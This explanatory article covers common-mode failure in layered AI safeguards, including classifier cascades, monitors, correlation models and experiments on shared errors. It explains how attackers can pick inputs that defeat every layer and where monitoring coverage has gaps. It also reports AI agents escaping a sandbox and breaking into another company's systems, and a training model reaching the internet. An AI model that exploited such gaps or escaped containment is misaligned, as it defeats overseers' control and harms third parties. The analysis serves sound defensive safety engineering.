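# Common-mode failure in AI safety measures, and how developers check for shared vulnerabilities

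## How AI developers layer their safety measures

Common-mode failure happens when several protections fail in the same way at the same time. Safety engineers look for it in aircraft, vehicles and medical equipment, where one fault could disable both a system and its backups. The same concern applies to companies that develop large AI models. A company that offers a language model to the public usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs filters around it, watches for misuse and tests the system before release. These are all safety measures, and those that act while the model is in use, such as filters and account monitoring, are safeguards.

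Developers combine safety measures because each one has weaknesses. Some users find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI considers it likely that any deep learning model has some jailbreaks that work across many different harmful requests. Combining measures therefore works better than using the best one alone only if, when a request defeats one measure, another tends to stop it.

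### The path of a harmful request

OpenAI restricts certain laboratory help for ordinary users of Astra, such as fixing a failed experiment with a respiratory virus, because the same skills can be used to develop medicines or weapons.

A user's message may first go to an input classifier. A classifier is a model that scores text, or another model's internal activity, as harmful or harmless and triggers a block if the score is harmful. An input classifier receives the message, in some designs together with the earlier conversation, and either stops the request or passes it to the main model.

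OpenAI screens conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier checks every conversation, determining only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes flagged content to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, that matches the main model's answer against a catalogue of threats and blocks high-risk answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar cascade, in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computing power. Developers screen in stages because running a language model over every message takes computing power and delays the answer, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a review of its members' practice.

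Safety measures are layers, in the strict sense, if all of them must fail before harm gets through. A cascade of a fast classifier and a slow model doesn't meet this definition, because the slow model examines only what the fast classifier flags, and a request the classifier misses gets past both. Using the slow model this way saves money and helps keep harmless requests from being blocked. OpenAI reduces the problem of missed requests by running two kinds of fast classifier side by side and escalating whatever either of them flags. One reads the main model's internal activity, and the other is an updated version of the classifier from earlier releases. These two classifiers are layers with respect to each other, since both must miss a harmful request for it to avoid escalation.

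Next, the main model receives the conversation, and its training determines whether it answers in full, gives a safe partial answer or refuses. Refusal is a tendency of the model itself, so an engineer can't remove it and inspect it as a separate component. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it rates as higher risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only refusals and don't show how many of the remaining requests a classifier would have stopped.

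If the model complies, an output classifier scores the answer. Earlier systems scored the answer by itself, so they could miss text that looks innocent alone but is harmful as a reply to a particular question. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore score each answer together with the conversation around it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read Astra's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a separate check. The system ends the answer if the check confirms harm and resumes it otherwise.

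Once a response passes the output classifier and reaches the user, only account monitoring remains. It uses the flags an account has collected and its behaviour over time to reach a decision about the user instead of the message. OpenAI's responses range from closer monitoring and stricter blocking to suspension or a ban, and employees review some cases. Such monitoring can reveal misuse that no single message shows. Some business customers do not let AI providers retain their data, and the older safeguards for these customers screened requests one at a time. Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has begun a public test of a system that looks for patterns across requests in storage that the customer controls. The company had earlier documented an operation that targeted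 roughly 50 organisations and spread its work over several AI agents and sessions.

Account monitoring usually takes effect after the user has received some output. OpenAI accepts this delay in its reasoning about biological weapons. It is less concerned about one answer that slips through because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which would give the safeguards more chances to catch the attacker. Those extra chances help only if the later requests do not defeat the safeguards in the same way as the first one did.

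An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may also cause harm by exceeding its instructions, even without a malicious user. To guard against this, OpenAI runs another monitor, which reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but its coverage depends on the interface, so the model has more layers around it for some users than for others. OpenAI does not apply the monitor in the Chat Completions API, an interface for software developers in which the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. When requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can raise an alert, but it cannot link the requests into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

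### Measures that act before release

Pretraining gives a model broad abilities but no dependable rules for using them. Developers then train this base model further on examples of good answers and refusals, and reward the answers preferred by human raters or by another AI model using written principles. The Frontier Model Forum treats the robustness of this training as an open problem. The training changes the model's behaviour but does not remove its underlying abilities, so an attacker who gets past the refusals can still reach the dangerous knowledge.

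Developers test a model with evaluations to decide whether to release it and which safeguards to put around it. The evaluations do not stop any requests themselves. Members of the Forum typically first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, they add protections and then assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An evaluation that misses a dangerous ability can therefore weaken every later layer at once.

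Anthropic tested its July 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, in both its finished form and a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. In a test on harmful influence campaigns, the helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run an operation by itself, and the finished model refused the tasks. These results support safety in different ways, because the lack of ability would protect people even if the refusals failed. How well such results predict behavior in ordinary use depends on the test. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026), Kumari reported Anthropic's warning that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

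### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of nuclear plants, which need surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable normal operation. They contrast this approach with another goal in AI research, finding a single technique reliable enough to ensure safety on its own.

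The usual picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error and accidents. In his Swiss cheese model, as Dung and Mai present it, each protection is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The model explains how imperfect layers can make up a good defence, but not why the holes are where they are. Layers made separately may have holes in different places, while layers made the same way may share them. An attacker also searches for a way through all the layers and can try again after each failure.

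Leading developers describe their safety measures as layers. For Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals, classifiers, and the later detection and disruption of threats. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies the phrase "defense in depth" to the whole life of a model, from sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research to protections against misuse after release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, by Zhang, Xia and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), presents a new misuse detector as an additional layer in the company's strategy. Dung and Mai point to Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its technical safety approach, which also applies defense in depth to the misuse of models.

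Such statements show that developers rely on layering, but cases in which one layer caught what another missed are better evidence that it works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes one such case. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet through a misconfigured network setting. Monitoring did not prevent the breach but flagged it within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring still worked after the network's isolation failed, presumably because a wrong network setting does not affect a system that reads the model's behaviour.

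OpenAI also replayed the records of an earlier incident in which its agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the expanded monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is weaker evidence, since OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what it had to catch.

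### Kinds of failure

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a safety measure has a non-negligible chance of failing. For a filter that reads one message at a time, a failure mode is a conversation whose harm becomes visible only over many messages. Engineers often use the term for the way a part fails, such as a valve sticking, but the difference is small in practice.

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone is enough to cause harm. If a medical syringe pump has one valve to control the dose and no backup, the valve is a single point of failure. Adding a second, independent control would fix this. Similarly, a training run has a single point of failure if only network isolation separates it from the outside world. In OpenAI's September incident, monitoring was in place as a backup to the isolation.

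In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, the safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give an example of common-mode failure in which systems fail together because they use the same software design. They suggest that the concept could help to assess the guardrails of AI models. For instance, an input classifier and an output classifier that both read messages one at a time would both pass every step of a harmful task if each step looked harmless.

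Common-cause failure means that several layers fail because of one cause, whether or not they fail in the same way. A flood can stop a pump and short-circuit the alarm that should report it. McDermid and colleagues also describe aircraft engines that burst their casings and cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. They classify such events separately, as "particular risks", but the effect is the same for backups that depend on those lines.

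Anthropic's misuse detector shows how two safety measures in an AI system can fail for the same reason. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to rate the safety of the conversation, so the same model is responsible for both refusing harmful requests and detecting them. If a user misleads Claude about the purpose of a request, it may both give an answer it should have withheld and fail to flag the conversation.

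The results so far suggest that the rating is still useful. Zhang and colleagues found that on Claude Fable 5 it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026 it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But the 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier. How much protection the rating adds behind the refusal depends on how well it works in the narrower set of conversations where the refusal has already failed.

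As McDermid and colleagues note, a common-cause failure can also be common-mode, and either can be a single point of failure. A developer may have four layers of safeguards that all depend on one component. OpenAI takes some account of this by training Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers and offline measures, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training removes one possible shared cause of failure, but it takes measurement to establish whether the refusals and classifiers then fail on different requests.

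A second layer adds protection to the extent that it stops the requests that defeat the first, and a good score on harmful requests in general doesn't show that it does. This is hard to check because a request that passes every layer triggers no alert. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, one way OpenAI monitors its agents is to send a random 5% of the activity that passed its first screening to another AI model for further review. Its most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic skip the screening and go straight to that review. The sample can reveal harmful activity that the screening missed and the reviewer caught, but harmful activity that both missed looks the same as harmless activity.

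## The probability that several layers fail together

Suppose a developer has ten layers and each lets through one harmful request in ten. If the layers fail independently, the probability that all ten fail on the same request is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, a request that defeats one defeats them all, so the probability is 0.1 and nine of the ten layers add nothing. Dung and Mai use these figures to show how much defence in depth depends on correlation. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred would be far worse than the ten independent layers, but ten times better than the ten perfectly correlated ones.

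Real safety measures fall between the two cases. Most methods for calculating where they fall come from work on nuclear plants, aircraft and software. In the examples below, an AI safety layer's failure rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through.

### Correlation between two layers

If layer A fails with probability pA and layer B with probability pB, the probability that both fail is

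P(A and B) = pA × pB + phi × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the probability that both layers would fail if their failures were independent. In the second term, phi is the phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, in this case whether each layer fails. The square root converts this correlation into a probability.

When two layers each fail 10% of the time and phi, the correlation between their failures, is 0, the probability that both fail together is 0.010. A fairly modest phi of 0.3 raises it almost fourfold, to 0.010 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, where 0.09 is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured a higher median phi, 0.43, between pairs of language models that judged whether an AI agent's actions were dangerous.

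Alotaibi and Ahmed point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) that a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but need not remove it. At a phi of 0.3, the second layer in the example stops 63% of the requests that got past the first, compared with 90% if the layers failed independently.

Correlation also affects which layer a developer should add. Suppose the existing layer fails on 10% of requests. One candidate fails on only 5%, but the existing layer also misses all of those, so adding it leaves a joint failure rate of 5%. Another candidate fails on 20%, but independently of the existing layer, so adding it lowers the joint rate to 2%. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even if it fails more often.

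Comparing phi between pairs of layers can mislead if their failure rates differ. Phi can reach 1 only when both layers fail equally often, because otherwise the layer that fails more often must sometimes fail alone. If one layer fails 1% of the time and the other 10%, phi cannot exceed about 0.30, even if the second fails every time the first does. Yang therefore also reports each phi as a fraction of the highest value that the two failure rates allow.

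With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the layers fail together. Suppose three layers each fail on 10% of requests, with a phi of 0.3 between every pair. The three layers never all fail at once if each pair's shared failures fall on different requests, but they all fail together 3.7% of the time if the shared failures fall on the same requests.

### The beta-factor model

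Engineers in the nuclear and process industries often handle larger groups of components by splitting the failures of each component into two kinds. In the beta-factor model, a share beta of the failures has a common cause that disables every component at once, and the rest happen independently. For two layers that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ beta × p + ((1 − beta) × p)²

If each layer fails with probability p = 0.1, and a tenth of those failures come from causes shared by all layers (beta = 0.1), two layers fail together with probability of about 0.018. Common causes contribute 0.01 and independent failures contribute 0.09² = 0.0081. Adding layers quickly shrinks the independent contribution but doesn't change the common-cause one. Ten such layers would still fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as ten fully independent layers.

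Engineers estimate beta from records of past failures, which are scarce. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a 1981 hardware report that claimed to have some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. The report considered a system of three components that needs at least two of them to work and must fail less than once in a thousand demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on 1.8% of demands. If they could also fail from common causes, each would realistically have to fail on less than 0.5% of demands.

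The model doesn't account for the possibility that a common cause can disable only some components, such as two out of four. Risk analysts for American nuclear plants often use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, in which they estimate separately how often an event disables one component, two components, and so on.

Littlewood raises a more basic doubt about whether beta stays constant as the components improve. Suppose a developer improves both layers in the example until each fails only 2% of the time. If beta stayed at 0.1, joint failures would fall from 1.8% to about 0.2%. But if the improvements removed only independent failures, the common cause would still disable both layers 1% of the time. Beta would rise to 0.5, and joint failures would fall only to about 1%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on which of these happens in practice. A developer who assumes a constant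 beta may therefore overestimate how much protection improvements in single layers add.

### Inputs that are hard for every layer

The beta factor measures common-cause failures but doesn't explain them. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately built components can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. They doubted that a single correlation number could describe how such programs fail, because the chance of a shared error probably changes from input to input.

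They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to the specification. For an input x, let d(x) be the share of those programs that would fail on it. This share is the input's difficulty. If someone picks two programs from the population independently, each fails on x with probability d(x), and both fail with probability d(x)². Averaging over all inputs, according to how often each occurs, gives the probability of joint failure:

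E[d²] = E[d]² + Var(d)

Here E is the average and Var(d) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term on the right is the joint failure probability if failures are independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and separately built programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

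Littlewood illustrates the idea with a computer-controlled aircraft. Landing in severe wind shear produces inputs that any team would find harder to program for than level flight in good weather. Hughes reached a similar result for hardware in 1987, with harsh operating conditions instead of hard inputs. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other pump is more likely to fail too.

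A second layer can add very little protection when the same requests are hard for both layers. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests each have a 1% chance of getting past any given layer, the other 10% each have a 91% chance, and the layers fail independently on any given request. Each layer then fails on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 10% of requests, and two layers both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 8.3%. Once the first layer has failed, the probability that the request is hard rises from 10% to 91%, so the second layer fails 83% of the time. Even ten such layers would all fail on 3.9% of requests.

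The layers in this example have no connection to each other. They fail independently on any given request, and the people who built them may never have met. Littlewood complains that software engineers had used "independent" loosely, as if independent development guaranteed independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee's result shows that independently developed programs can still have dependent failures.

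Even programs that rarely fail can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one hypothetical population, the average program failed on 0.02% of inputs, about 99% of inputs caused no failures in any program, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would have a failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs were more difficult than others, reaching that rate took seventeen versions.

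Adding versions to a majority vote makes a wrong majority more likely on any input that more than half of all programs would get wrong. But when harm requires every layer to fail, an extra layer can't make joint failure more likely, though it may block more harmless requests.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been built. A particular pair may do better, and may even fail on entirely different inputs. The formula is also hard to use for prediction, because developers seldom have enough versions to estimate how difficulty varies across inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the model essentially conceptual for this reason. The model gives developers reason to expect a positive correlation between failures, but they have to measure its size.

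### Layers built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from one population, so an input has the same difficulty for each of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens when the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input then has one difficulty for programs built by method A and another for those built by method B, and the probability of joint failure becomes

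E[dA × dB] = E[dA] × E[dB] + Cov(dA, dB)

The covariance, Cov(dA, dB), is positive if the inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. If those inputs tend to be easy for the other method, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Continuing the earlier example, suppose layer A has a difficulty of 0.91 on 10% of requests and 0.01 on the rest. Layer B has the same two difficulties, but its hard requests are a different 10%. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, but they now fail together on only 0.19% of requests, about a fifth of the rate under independence.

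Yang proposes comparing such results by the number of independent layers that would give the same joint failure probability. If every layer fails with probability p, this number is ln P(all fail) / ln p. If the failure rates differ, Yang uses their geometric mean for p. The following values are for two layers that each fail 10% of the time.

| Relation between the two layers | Both fail | Equivalent number of independent layers |
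|---|---|---|
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 1.0 |
| Same hard requests, as in the Eckhardt and Lee example | 8.3% | 1.1 |
| Phi of 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.4 |
| Beta of 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| Independent | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| Different hard requests, as in the Littlewood and Miller example | 0.19% | 2.7 |

On the same scale, the ten layers for which the same requests were hard failed together 3.9% of the time, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent layers.

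Littlewood thinks the covariance will probably not be negative in practice, because some inputs are hard for almost any method. Even when the covariance is positive, using different methods can reduce joint failure, as long as their hard inputs do not overlap completely. Other things being equal, joint failure is most likely when two methods have identical difficulties, the case Eckhardt and Lee described.

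When teams are forced to differ, someone has to decide how their versions will differ and fit together. Littlewood warns that these decisions can introduce new common weaknesses into the overall design.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs in safety-critical systems. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the Swedish state railway used two to control signals and points around Gothenburg. Reliability calculations for such systems commonly assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) was the first large published test of this assumption.

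Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program once it had passed its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, which gave them nine programs from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. They then ran all 27 on one million new test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

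The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the test cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases, including two on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, they would have failed together on about 126 test cases. The difference was far too large to be due to chance, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

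Some pairs of programs overlapped much more than the total suggests. In one pair, written by students who lived about 3,000 miles apart, the Irvine program failed on less than 0.1% of all test cases, but those included all 323 cases on which the Virginia program failed.

Many of the shared mistakes concerned subtle points of mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, so rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Others checked for only one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults affected more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They also considered whether compilers and tests catch most of the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the shared ones. Testing would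 then raise beta, which is the case Littlewood worries about.

The experiment drew sustained criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They argued that the Virginia and Irvine students had worked without proper development standards, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Avizienis and his colleagues also cited their later study of six programs, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

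Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence. A test must check whether the programs fail on the same inputs, which the published papers on the six programs did not report. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had made programs fail together. They added that their students had tested the programs before submitting them, and that these programs failed less often than the ones whose failure rates the Los Angeles researchers had published.

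The criticism about standards became much weaker after a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The programmers used a development method close to the one that Avizienis favoured, and the programs still did not fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes the experiment, and its co-authors include both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly.

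Redundancy still helped in both experiments. By the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, their average program failed on 0.07% of test cases and a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004%, about one seventeenth as often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.0001%. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

All of this evidence comes from small programs that students wrote, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications. It does show that programs developed separately don't necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that engineers can't simply assume independence, because no experiment can confirm it at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.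 According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), some programmers have started to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they may well contain the same mistakes.

### Attackers who choose the hardest inputs

Knight and Leveson tested their programs on randomly generated inputs, and the formulas above likewise weight each input by how often it occurs. An attacker can instead concentrate on the inputs most likely to succeed.

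In the Eckhardt and Lee example, two layers fail together on 8.3% of harmful requests, but an attacker who sends only the hard requests gets past both 83% of the time. Ten layers all fail together on 3.9% of harmful requests, and the same attacker gets past them 39% of the time.

The gap grows as hard requests become rarer. Suppose that one harmful request in 10,000 has a difficulty of 0.91 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.001. In a random sample, two layers would fail together about once in 12,000 requests, so a developer who tested a few thousand might never see a joint failure. An attacker who had learned to recognise the hard requests would still succeed 83% of the time. Even an attacker who sent 10,000 harmful requests at random would have a better than even chance of at least one success, although account monitoring would have many chances to detect the attempts.

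These figures still treat each layer as a random draw from a population. A deployed system has particular layers, and if they respond the same way each time, an input that defeats them all once will do so again. The attacker then needs to find only one. If that input is one of the broadly applicable jailbreaks that OpenAI considers likely to exist, the attacker can use it for many harmful requests.

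Against an attacker who chooses inputs, layers built by different methods offer more protection than their average suggests. The attacker's best option is the available request with the highest probability that both layers fail, dA × dB. In the Littlewood and Miller example, no request was hard for both layers, so even the best choice succeeded with a probability of only 0.91 × 0.01, or about 0.9%. When the layers shared hard requests, that probability was 83%. The protection from using different methods lasts until the attacker finds or constructs a request that is hard for both layers.

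Failure rates can also change sharply without an attacker. In Yang's study, a set of fixed rules for blocking dangerous agent actions missed 13.4% of them overall but 52.9% in a dataset from a field the rules did not target. Yang did not include an attacker who adapts to the safeguards, and warns that the worst case cannot be inferred from the measured correlations.

The correlation is harder to interpret when there is an attacker. The formula for two layers applies when both receive the same input, but Alotaibi and Ahmed note that researchers who attack each layer separately end up with different prompts for each. The correlation between those results shows whether the same harmful tasks can get past both layers, and it may differ widely from the rate at which a single prompt defeats both. Neither figure predicts how well an attack on the complete system will work, partly because one layer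 can alter the input before the next receives it.

In their results, a single layer's failure rate also depended heavily on the attacker. With a separate classifier in place, one type of attack succeeded 3% of the time, while a second type succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who had tested only the first type would have underestimated the layer's failure rate in every formula for joint failure.

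## What classifiers and filters have in common

An attacker's best chance is a request that is hard for every layer to catch, and such requests are more likely to exist when the layers have something in common. Two classifiers from separate teams may miss the same harmful requests because both teams started from the same model, trained on the same examples or followed the same policy. A developer can find many of these shared causes in its own records before it measures any failures.

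### Shared models and training data

Developers usually make a safety classifier by further training an existing language model. According to the survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), these classifiers typically start from openly available models and learn from red-teaming data, which comes from deliberate attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Different products can therefore share a base model. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) lists Mistral-7B as the base of the classifier WildGuard, and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists it as the base of MD-Judge, a classifier from another research group. A company that checked its model's inputs with WildGuard and its outputs with MD-Judge would be using two classifiers built on the same base model.

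If that base model handles a language or a technical subject poorly, both classifiers start with the same weakness. Further training corrects it only if the training examples cover it. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examined a model trained for cybersecurity and found that the training had mostly sharpened structures already present in the base model. The training had also created weaknesses that the base model didn't show on the same test cases. Two classifiers built on the same base model may therefore share an inherited weakness and also develop different ones in training.

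*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between judges, which are language models that rate or compare other models' answers. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model, with only the random seed changed, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The two judges' errors were therefore far from identical, but even different models did not err independently.

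Classifiers with different base models can still share a defect that comes from their training data. If two teams train on the same collection of harmful examples and it contains no long conversations, both classifiers may learn to recognise harm only in single messages. Developers also use language models to write training examples. Any kind of request that the model never writes will be missing from the training of every classifier that uses its output.

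McDermid and colleagues apply this reasoning to a proposed safety argument called deference, in which a developer relies on the judgement of an AI advisor, at least as credible as human decision-makers, that another AI model poses no catastrophic risk. They object that "AI is guarding AI", which seems prone to common-mode failure unless the advisor is a different model trained on different data. Two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, even if they don't fail in exactly the same way.

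McDermid and colleagues raise a related concern about developers who adapt one general-purpose model twice, by further training or by connecting it to documents it can look up. A limitation of the underlying model might then affect both adaptations in the same way, which developers would need to investigate. This concern follows from ordinary safety engineering, where a search for common causes covers a system's design and development as well as the finished product.

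Their condition is also hard to meet fully because large language models learn from overlapping collections of public text. Even a developer who buys a second model from another company can't assume it was trained on different data.

### Shared policies, inputs and services

A developer may use the same written policy on what counts as harmful to label training examples, instruct human raters, prompt judges and score tests. If the policy leaves out a kind of harm, every classifier can follow it correctly and still let that harm through, and the tests will count the result as a success. Car engineers use the term "safety of the intended function" for whether a system is safe when it works as intended, and McDermid and colleagues see a similar concern in work on AI models. Giving each layer its own policy would make a shared gap less likely, but users would then get contradictory refusals.

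Safeguards may also share the text they read. An input filter, the main model and an output classifier may all have only the user's own account of what a request is for. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to another dependence in the system they tested. All seven safeguards surrounded one main model, and several used its word probabilities or internal activity, so an input that pushes the model away from its usual refusals could make those safeguards less reliable at the same time. They treat this as a reason to measure joint failure, since correlated failures could have other causes.

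Yang found that a judge's errors can depend heavily on the information it receives. In one set of 87 dangerous agent actions, a judge from DeepSeek failed to stop seven when it was given only the actions, but stopped all 87 when it was also given a description written by a person. Such descriptions often named the threat, which is help that a deployed judge wouldn't reliably have. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the misses came from missing information, which a second judge given the same text would also lack.

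A shared instruction can have a similar effect. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a self-published study that lists a bot as co-author, reports that severely conflicting instructions made joint failures among models about 4.3 times as frequent. The study does not estimate how often models encounter such instructions in ordinary use.

Several classifiers may also run on the same software service. An outage can then stop them all, and harmful messages can get through if the system lets messages pass while it waits for a result. If the service delivers only part of a conversation, every classifier that depends on it classifies incomplete text.

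A service can replace one model with another in ways that are hard to notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases, but the service answered 50 of them with Claude Opus 4.8. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was the model name recorded with each reply. The substitutions affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one set and 32% in another. A developer who rents two models from one service for diversity could therefore use the same model for both roles for a while without noticing.

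People are also a shared cause of failure. If one team writes the policy, chooses the training examples and invents the test prompts, all three will omit any harm that nobody on the team thought of. Test prompts can also lose their value once developers use them for repairs. In Yang's study, a team had tuned its written rules on one collection of cases. With a second collection, it had added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap and then kept the case in the collection. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each collection, far fewer than in the field they did not target. If developers repair several safeguards with the same prompts, all of them will score well on those prompts, but none will have been tested on what the prompts leave out.

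### Evidence that language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can test whether different models make the same mistakes without knowing how companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

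When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the differences between their ratings and human ratings were also correlated.

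Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points more on HELM. A shared architecture, which Kim and colleagues could identify only for the Hugging Face models, added about 8 points. Accurate models agreed more with each other even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. In one HELM pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

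Random choice is a generous comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Counting shared wrong answers also leaves out how confident each model was. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed the second problem with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

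A model gives each possible answer a probability. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would choose the same answer if each drew one according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the figure for two independent models of the same accuracy. If the models give the correct answer average probabilities of p1 and p2, and each question has k options, then

expected agreement = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) / (k − 1)

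Two models with p1 = p2 = 0.8 on five-option questions have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/4 = 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.79, CAPA is 0.14/0.35 = 0.4. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more similar.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, counting only similarity between models from different developers. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. They also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the models being judged. A Qwen judge, for instance, rated a small Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice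 version.

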